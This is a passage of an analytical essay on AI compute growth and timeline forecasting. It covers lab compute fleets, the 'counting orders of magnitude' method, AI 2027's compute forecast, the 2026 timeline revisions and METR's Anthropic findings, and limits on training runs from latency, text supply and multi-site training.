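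The estimates for 2025 are already out of date. OpenAI's spending plans suggest its computing power will more than triple in 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second. That is more computing power than OpenAI's entire fleet had nine months earlier.

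### Research, training and serving users

Automated research will depend on the chips a lab can spare from serving customers. OpenAI split its computing power evenly between research and inference in 2025, which left roughly 900,000 H100e for research at the end of the year. Research had a larger share in 2024, about three quarters of OpenAI's reported $6.8 billion cloud bill on Denain and Wu's figures. If OpenAI divided its chips in the same proportions as its spending, it had about 280,000 H100e for research at the end of 2024. Its research compute then grew a little over threefold in 2025, while its whole fleet grew four-and-a-half-fold, because most of the new chips went to ChatGPT and its other products.

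Final training runs use a small share of compute. If they took a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2025, as they had in 2024, they used around 5% of the company's compute.

Anthropic put about 60% of its 2025 compute spending into research, which would be about 700,000 H100e. The best evidence for Google DeepMind is a line in Alphabet's accounts that consists mostly of shared AI research. Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence of about a million H100e for research. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, has estimated that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of all Google's computing capacity, which would be more than a million H100e. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have been closer in research compute than in total compute, since OpenAI had by far the most users to serve.

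Measuring computing power in H100e can also understate how much useful work a fleet of chips does. *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. This difference affects estimates of how many automated researchers a lab could run.

### The missing training runs

The largest training run in Epoch AI's published data is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. Epoch AI's table of notable models with known or estimated training compute stops in September 2025, and its coverage becomes sparse well before then. It has no closed language models from OpenAI after GPT-4.5 or from Anthropic after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from February 2025, so GPT-5 is missing. Its newest Gemini is 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. Most entries after February 2025 are models whose developers released the weights.

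Some of the older compute estimates are weak too. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores. This is reasonable for a rough estimate, but using it to study how scores depend on compute is circular.

The choice of models also affects the trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives growth by a factor of 4.1 a year for notable AI models of every kind since 2010, while a later fit gives 4.7. Over ten years, that difference compounds to nearly a factor of four. In an earlier study, Epoch AI left out two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because they would have changed the shape of the curve.

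If the computing power used for the largest training run had kept growing fivefold each year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. Nobody has disclosed a run of that size, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a fifth of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI had projected from earlier trends that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but the table contains three.

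Secrecy could account for much of that shortfall, but labs have also had good reasons to hold back from very large training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that labs have been using large amounts of compute on experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to a long and expensive run. Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any other model at the time, but it wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

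Growth of 5 times a year therefore describes training runs well from 2020 to early 2025, but it is doubtful for runs since then. Estimates of the labs' total compute cover a shorter period, but they are based on power, spending and chip counts, which are harder to hide. Total compute was still growing about fourfold a year in 2025, and a lab that kept its final training runs small could use the rest of its compute to test ideas.

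## How do forecasters turn compute trends into dates?

To get a date from a growth rate, a forecaster has to decide how much growth is enough. One way is to take an earlier leap in ability, estimate how much extra computing power and efficiency went into it, and project when the industry will have added as much again. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this method famous in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and called it "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude).

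### Counting orders of magnitude

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so forecasters can add the two growth rates when both are measured in orders of magnitude. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it gains about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. If better methods also make each FLOP 3.2 times as effective every year, they add another 0.5. Effective compute then grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 16-fold.

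Forecasters usually measure progress against the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, which is 3.7 orders of magnitude more. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods added one or two more, which makes the whole jump roughly five. At 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, another five would take 4.2 years from GPT-4's release in March 2023, so a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2 would arrive in mid-2027.

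The efficiency rate is the less certain of the two. The best data come from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given accuracy fell by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models from 2012 to 2023, with wider error bars. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every six months, which is slightly faster, at 0.6 orders of magnitude a year.

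Patel and Han's small-scale experiments point to a lower rate. If the gains they found from better text and better designs multiply, efficiency improved 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, or 1.9 times (0.28 orders of magnitude) a year. The rate at the frontier is probably higher because some improvements, such as the Chinchilla correction, save more at larger scale, but labs have mostly stopped publishing the figures needed to confirm this.

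The table shows how far the date moves when the rates change. The lower growth rate for compute, 2.5 times a year, is the growth rate of world chip sales, which training runs can't outpace forever. The last column is based on the assumption that automating AI research requires an increase of seven orders of magnitude instead of five.

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Sum (OOM per year) | Five OOMs after GPT-4 | Seven OOMs after GPT-4 |
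|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3.2× | 1.20 | mid-2027 | early 2029 |
| 5× | 1.9× | 0.98 | spring 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 2.5× | 3.2× | 0.90 | late 2028 | end of 2030 |
| 2.5× | 1.9× | 0.68 | mid-2030 | mid-2033 |

With the target fixed at five, the slowest combination gives a date three years later than the fastest. Raising the target to seven delays the date by 20 months at the fastest rate and by almost three years at the slowest, so an error in the target shifts the date more when growth is slow.

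### Aschenbrenner's forecast and how it has held up

Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027. If compute and efficiency each add half an order of magnitude a year, together they add four orders of magnitude in four years. His best guess was about five, within a range of three to six. The total reaches five if compute adds three orders of magnitude instead of two, which he thought would take a cluster costing over $100 billion.

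He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", meaning fixes that let a model use abilities it already has. The models of 2024 did little reasoning before answering, had no long-term memory and could barely use a computer. He thought fixing these problems would turn a chatbot into something like a remote coworker, but he found these gains hard to put on the same scale as the others and left them out of the sum. He saw running out of internet text as the main risk, though he guessed labs would find a way around it.

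His compute forecast did well for about two years. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 (1.4 orders of magnitude), which was ahead of his schedule. Since then, nobody has disclosed a larger run. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that the large gains on mathematics and science tests in 2025 came mostly without larger training runs.

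The forecast of abilities has been more accurate so far. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after the essay, and announced its automated research intern two years later. The intern still depends on human direction, so Aschenbrenner's milestone hasn't arrived, but his date is a year away. If he is right, it will be largely because of gains he left out of the sum.

### The supply side of AI 2027

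In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Romeo Dean's forecast of computing power for the scenario, *Compute Forecast* (2025), is based on chip production. It projects that chip performance per unit of area would grow 1.35 times a year, and that the total chip area produced would grow 1.65 times a year, limited by the supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Together, these would increase the world's stock of AI computing power about 2.25 times a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

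Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow faster than the world's total because its share would rise by a factor of 1.5 each year, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to as much as 20% three years later. With the world's total growing by a factor of 2.25 each year, the company's compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 each year, or about 40-fold in three years. The scenario's count of AI researchers at work in 2027 depends on this stock of chips.

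Epoch AI's later estimates let us check the first part of the forecast. Dean used OpenAI as the example of a leading company, and the table's 2025 figure for OpenAI is the 2024 starting point multiplied by 3.4.

| | Dean's figure (million H100e) | Epoch AI's estimate (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2024 | 8.5 | about 7 |
| World, end of 2025 | 18 | about 20 sold, 12 to 16 running |
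| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | about 1.6 | 1.74 |

This is a good record for a forecast of something that roughly triples every year. If anything, Dean was too cautious, since the world and OpenAI both started with less compute than he thought and ended 2025 level with his forecast or above it. He forecasts 40 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2026. Reaching that from 20 million requires sales of 20 million in 2026, only about one and a half times those of 2025, and sales have been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. OpenAI plans to more than triple its compute in 2026, which would bring it to at least 5.2 million H100e, and Dean's growth rate gives 5.3 million.

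Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, judged compute to be mostly on pace, with the largest training run as the likely exception. They doubted that any leading company had done a run much larger than GPT-4.5's, but were very unsure.

Their scenario predicted faster progress in AI abilities than occurred in 2025. For example, they predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above their prediction of $18 billion. They compared the pace of real progress with the scenario's for each prediction, and in February 2026 they put the combined pace at about 65% of the scenario's. At that rate, ten months of the scenario take more than fifteen months in reality. In July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%.

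The forecasters graded their own work, and the average combines very different measures. A critic quoted in a discussion at Second Thoughts pointed out that the speed-up of AI research, which matters most for the scenario, was at only 17% of its predicted level. Benchmark scores and data center construction had pulled the average up. The objection was fair, but by November 2026 the forecasters had new evidence that reversed it.

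### Forecasts that start from a requirement

Counting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 assumes that the next jump of the same size will be enough. Other forecasters try to estimate how much compute is needed. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), which estimates the compute required to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra used the brain as a guide. If a brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s, it does about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years (about 10^9 seconds). All the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution comes to about 10^41 FLOP. She placed several estimates between these extremes, based on how much training a neural network of roughly the brain's size might need.

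Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors weighted several estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI, then projected falling chip prices, better algorithms and growing budgets to find when a developer could afford each amount. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. She is open about the uncertainty, but the estimates span 17 orders of magnitude, so the weights largely determine the answer. The lowest estimate is the amount of computation a human brain performs in 30 years. GPT-4 was trained with about 20 times that amount and could not do a researcher's job, so the lowest estimate was too low for the methods of 2023, but this is little evidence about the rest of the range.

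Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model also assumes that full automation requires a certain amount of effective compute, but it makes investment respond to progress. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips, until AI can do them all. Users can change the assumptions, including the compute requirement, and see the consequences. GATE can therefore be used to find the date that a given requirement implies, but it cannot be used to test whether that requirement is right.

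The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model also estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. The forecasters inferred this from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. They also allowed for AI speeding up its own development, and for slower growth in chips and staff. The resulting dates were later than the scenario's. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the model put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

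### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a method based on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The method assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals.

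Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level for an Automated Coder at 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. The date would be late 2027 with a doubling time of 3.5 months, or mid-2029 with a present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in an earlier METR study. The group also tried extrapolating the revenue of the leading AI company, and Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizon gave almost the same date. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he chose the parameters for all three extrapolations.

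METR's investigation of Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that they found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The researchers were confident that faster growth of training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

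A forecaster who extrapolated from the old growth rates would have missed this speedup. Suppose effective compute had been growing by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, with 0.7 from more compute and 0.5 from better methods, and that benchmark scores rise linearly with its logarithm. Progress 1.9 times as fast would then require about 2.3 orders of magnitude a year. If compute still supplies 0.7, better methods must supply about 1.6, which is a 38-fold gain each year instead of 3.2-fold. The real figure depends on Anthropic's own growth rates, but forecasters can't assume that methods will keep improving at the old rate.

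Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration to conclude that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. That speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Lifland's previous median was around 2030.

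They reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027. An estimate based on self-reported productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median was February 2027.

Nearly all of this rests on one company's data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves and that Anthropic's redactions limited what they could publish. The researchers would not have been surprised by a true acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If it was 1.3-fold and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution was about 1.24-fold, which would be much less surprising under the old model.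 In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under even, and thinks some people are overreacting to evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier.

The cause of an acceleration is also hard to identify while it is happening. When progress sped up in the spring, Todd doubted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers much more productive. The speedup may instead have come from a bigger model. Anthropic's Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times larger.

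In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave a chance of over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He based this forecast on many separate tests of AI development work rather than on adding up orders of magnitude. The best score on SWE-bench rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. When asked to speed up the training of a small language model, Anthropic's models went from a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But when models had to fine-tune other models, they scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human researchers.

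Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he argues that it may not need to, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. His forecast depends on this claim. If he overestimates how much of AI research is engineering of this kind, high scores on engineering tests are much weaker evidence of when AI could do the whole job.

### Thresholds, double counting and finite inputs

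Nobody knows what level on any of these scales corresponds to automated research. Clark puts the best time horizon in early 2026 at about 12 hours, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. On that trend, automated research would arrive in January 2027 if it requires a horizon of one month of human work (about 167 hours), or in late 2027 if it requires a year. *METR Time Horizons* compares this trend with METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, which gives spring 2028 and mid-2030 for the same thresholds. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough for automated research.

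The faster effective compute grows, the less an error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast date. At 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, a tenfold error moves the date by only ten months. Forecasters who disagree widely about the requirement can therefore still give similar dates, but those dates spread out once growth slows.

Forecasters can easily count efficiency gains twice. If they measure efficiency by the cost of reaching a given test score, the measure already includes gains from longer reasoning and better fine-tuning, and adding "unhobbling" counts those gains again. Aschenbrenner tried to avoid this by counting only improvements to the base model as efficiency, but some of his supporting evidence was about prices: the cost of getting half the answers right on a set of competition mathematics problems fell about 1,000-fold in under two years. He recognized that savings in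 running a model don't necessarily carry over to training one. Labs may also find some efficiency gains only because they have more compute, in which case the compute and efficiency trends are not really separate. If half of the 0.5 is double counting, the mid-2027 date in the first row of the table moves to mid-2028.

Exponential growth also ends when an input runs out. In Dean's forecast, a company with 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027 would have all of it by the end of 2031 if its share kept growing 1.5 times a year. After that, its compute could grow no faster than the world's. Dean also expected the supply of silicon wafers to slow growth in total chip area from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25 after 2027. Including improvements in the chips, the world's AI compute would then grow about 1.7 times a year, half the leading company's earlier rate of 3.4.

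Aschenbrenner noted that spending can go from a million dollars per model to hundreds of billions only once, and that designers can specialize chips for AI only once. He expected effective compute to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s, followed by a "slow slog" after the early 2030s. He therefore thought forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude rather than years. Doing so puts a lot of probability on the next few years, when effective compute passes many possible thresholds quickly, and spreads the rest thinly over the decades after. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have the same shape, because they project that growth in both compute and research staff will slow. Evidence that AI research is harder to automate than expected can therefore push a forecast back much further than equally strong evidence in the other direction would bring it forward.

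## Can a single training run keep growing?

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, examined whether it was technically possible for training compute to keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030. The largest known training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six more years of growth at that rate would lead to runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.

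### The 2024 study

Researchers examined four constraints on the size of a training run: electricity, chips, training data and latency (unavoidable delays inside the run). For each, they estimated what would be available by 2030 and calculated the largest run it would allow. They assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one company could get 10% to 40% of the available power or chips for it.

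| Constraint | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | about 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

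"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" (Epoch AI, 2024) concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Power would probably become the limit first, followed by chips. The report left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars such a run would require.

At first, training runs grew faster than the study's trend, but the largest known run is still Grok 4's. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 400 times larger. If no lab has secretly done a larger run than Grok 4's, runs would have to grow about 4.5 times a year from now on to reach that size by the end of 2030, which is close to the historical rate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projected runs of about 10^29 FLOP by 2030 and again found no clear technical obstacle.

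None of the four constraints seems to explain the pause since Grok 4. OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025. At 30% of their rated speed, these could do almost 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, nearly ten times Grok 4's total, though a good reason not to do such a run is that it would have left no chips for experiments.

### The latency wall

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text forward through all the layers, then work backward through them to calculate how to adjust each parameter. They can't start on a layer until the previous one has finished, or start the next step until they have updated the parameters. Extra chips can share the work within a layer, but they can't remove these waits.

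Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a run this allows. On an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, even a tiny matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds. Chips also need a few microseconds to exchange results, so the calculation assumes 9 microseconds per multiplication. In the simplified model, each layer requires two successive multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With 100 layers, a training step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

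About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. If each batch contains 4 million tokens, the model can train on about 8.7 × 10^15 tokens. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 430 trillion parameters, and the run would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. On these assumptions, adding more chips could not make a three-month run any larger. Epoch AI's latency estimate in the 2024 study came from a similar calculation, with larger batches, longer delays and up to nine months of training.

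The ceiling is 40,000 times Grok 4's compute, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If a lab can process twice as many tokens in the same time, it can also train a model twice as large, so the ceiling rises fourfold. Cutting the delays tenfold would raise it a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought that was about the most that hardware like today's could offer.

Larger batches would also raise it, but they stop helping at some point. Each token in a batch gives a noisy indication of how the parameters should change, and averaging over more tokens reduces the noise. Once the average is accurate enough, more tokens add little. An approximation from 2018 gives the reduction in loss from one step as

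ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_crit/b)

where b is the batch size, ΔL_max is the reduction from an unlimited batch, and b_crit is the "critical batch size". A batch of a tenth of the critical size achieves 9% of the maximum, a batch of exactly the critical size achieves 50%, and one ten times larger achieves 91%. Going from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size therefore takes ten times the compute per step for 5.5 times the progress. The next tenfold increase gives only 1.8 times the progress.

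It matters a great deal how fast the critical size grows as models improve, but nobody knows the rate at frontier scale. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reasoned that a better model makes subtler errors, which take more text to detect. They estimated that the critical size rises about 1.5-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported about 2.1-fold.

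Some later work points to a rate in between. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from Zhang and colleagues in which the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the amount of text matters much more than model size. If text and model size grow together, the critical batch size grows about 1.7-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

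For a run on 2,000 trillion tokens, Zhang's formula gives a critical batch size of about 360 million tokens, 90 times the batch in the calculation above. That would raise the ceiling about 8,000-fold if the model still had 100 layers. But models usually get deeper as they grow. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rule of thumb, a model with 430 trillion parameters would have nearly 800 layers, and the ceiling would still rise more than a hundredfold. These estimates are an enormous extrapolation, because *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* applied the formula to runs of at most 152 billion tokens.

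The critical batch size also changes during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it in two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then leveled off. A lab can therefore begin with small batches and enlarge them later. Doing this with the smaller model gave a slightly lower loss than the original run, with 43% fewer steps.

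### Chips that wait for data

Chips would start to sit idle long before a run reached the latency wall. When more chips share a matrix multiplication, each gets a smaller piece of it. Halving a piece in all three dimensions leaves an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data, so the chip has to move twice as much data for each calculation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that an H100 needs matrices about 900 numbers on a side to stay busy.

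They simulated three-month runs on H100s to find the size at which the chips fell below 80% of the speed a single chip can sustain. The table gives their results for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

| Assumption | Run size at which chips fall below 80% (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s as sold, in servers of eight | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 10^29 |
| Links between all chips as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10^29 |
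| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
| H100s as sold, with DeepSeek's faster batch growth | 3 × 10^33 |

Shorter delays or faster links alone gain a factor of 5 or 20, but together they gain a factor of 2,500. Larger batches would do even more, with no new hardware. Wider models with fewer layers would also help, although the researchers found little work on how much performance a lab would lose by building them.

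A lab can go past these sizes, up to the latency wall, if it accepts that some chips will sit idle. It would probably run out of money first, since renting enough H100s for a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 prices. Hardware improvements also help, because Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 chips through their fastest links, compared with eight in the simulated servers.

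### Why a run shouldn't last longer than about nine months

A lab can get more compute out of the same chips by training for longer, but a longer run has to start earlier, with older methods and chips. A competitor that starts later can use better ones and still finish on the same day. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year, for a combined 4.05-fold annual improvement.

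Suppose a lab with a fixed budget wants the best possible model on a certain date. If the run lasts d years, it must start d years earlier, when methods and chips were worse by a combined factor of 4.05^d. The run's effective compute is proportional to d / 4.05^d, which is largest when d = 1/ln(4.05), or 0.71 years (8.6 months). A two-year run would achieve less than half as much effective compute. Because both rates of improvement are uncertain, Epoch AI puts the optimum between 6 and 14 months.

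If training runs keep getting about 1.4 times longer each year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, so an increase that would have taken four years would take five. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* points out that developers might respond by adding chips faster, which would require more power.

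Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. By the formula above, a two-month run achieves about half the effective compute of an 8.6-month run with the same budget, and it frees the chips for other work much sooner.

Faster progress in methods also makes long runs less attractive. If methods were improving 38-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration based on METR's findings at Anthropic, the best length for a run would be only three months. Faster AI research could therefore slow the growth of individual training runs.

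### Running out of text

Frontier labs train their models on text from the internet, and the amount of text they use has grown faster than the internet. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contained about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, while the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion. The total could be as low as 100 trillion if it counts only text in existing collections, or as high as 3,000 trillion if it includes private data.

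At 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, which would take about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 150 times Grok 4's compute, but less than half of the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible. Labs also discard a lot of poor-quality text (filtering for one well-known collection removed about 85%), but they can train on the good text several times.

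Training sets have grown about 2.7 times a year. Starting from 15 trillion tokens in mid-2024, they would reach 100 trillion in mid-2026, 500 trillion in early 2028 and 1,000 trillion in late 2028. *AI in 2030* says that public text could plausibly run out before 2027 and that on current trends a frontier run could use all of it before 2030.

These dates assume that training runs keep growing. A run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, needs only about 18 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio. Labs often train smaller models on more text than this, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Even so, runs of this size are unlikely to use up the text on the web.

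Images and video could add to the supply of training data. Epoch AI's central guess was that they would contribute the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens of text, assuming 22 tokens for each image or second of video. But some models turn a single image into 1,024 tokens, so the conversion is very uncertain. It is also unclear how much a model learns about reasoning from videos.

The other source is synthetic data, which AI models write. This works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a model can write many solutions to a programming problem, and the lab keeps those that pass the tests. In Epoch AI's example, a lab uses an existing model to write the training data for a new one with ten times its training compute. The existing model has about a third as many parameters as the new one, and it uses ten times the usual compute to reason at length so that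 its text is good enough. Writing each token takes about 6.3 FLOP per parameter of the new model, while training on it takes about 6. Synthetic data would therefore roughly double the compute needed for the run.

Reinforcement learning needs even less human text. According to *AI in 2030*, DeepSeek's R1 used tens of millions of tokens of problems with checkable answers and generated trillions of tokens while learning to solve them. The computing power goes into attempting problems, so the stock of web text hardly matters.

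As of late 2026, a shortage of text doesn't seem to be holding back the leading labs. The sharp fall in OpenAI's model loss since February would be surprising if the company lacked useful training data. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of that fall came from synthetic data. Synthetic data may also help less with research taste, which computers can't easily check. For automating AI research, good examples of research taste could be scarcer than text.

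### Training at several sites

If no single site has enough power for a training run, a lab can split the run among several data centers. In the simplest method, each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of every batch. The sites then combine their results and make the same update to every copy. Larger models need faster connections because the sites have to exchange more data at each step.

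Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) works through an example of a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites near existing gas plants in the eastern US, connected by a 4,800 km ring of optical fiber. The run lasts 100 days and uses 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4, to train a model of 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens.

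Epoch AI assumed a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which means about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, but sending the updates takes much longer. Finishing in 0.22 seconds would require a connection of 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) per second between each pair of neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would make the run at most 5% longer.

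The example depends heavily on the batch size. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, each step would have to take 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds could nearly double the length of the run. More fiber would help, but the 24-millisecond delay would remain and would add about 9% by itself. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because a network of sites is harder to build and has more points of failure.

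Companies have already begun to spread training across multiple buildings and data centers. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and in 2025 Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 km apart. In October 2025, Microsoft opened a data center in Atlanta and linked it to one in Wisconsin so that both can work on the same training job. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that the company laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, and that the availability of land and power required it to spread the work out.

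Connections between sites are improving too. WhiteFiber (2026), an American infrastructure company, sent 111 trillion bits per second between two points 83 km apart. Epoch AI's example would need about 54 such links between neighboring sites, often over longer distances. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are all developing equipment or network designs for linking distant sites, though long-distance communication still causes delays.

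Sites can also exchange data less often. In the DiLoCo method, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before combining its results with the others'. This cuts communication by a factor of up to 500, but the model learns a little less from the same compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute.

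Google DeepMind has since developed a version in which the sites don't have to wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of only 2 to 5 billion bits per second. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed less than a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Frontier models are far larger than 12 billion parameters, so the loss in quality at their scale is still unknown.

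Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites, because most of the work is running the model to produce attempts at problems. A site can do this with a copy of the model that is a few training steps out of date and send back only the results. As labs move more of their training compute into reinforcement learning, they depend less on finding one site with enough power for all of it.

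## Can enough chips be made?

A lab needs the chips for a training run no matter how it spreads the run out. Whether chip sales can keep growing 2.5-fold a year depends on a supply chain in which a handful of companies control the critical steps.

### From wafer to server

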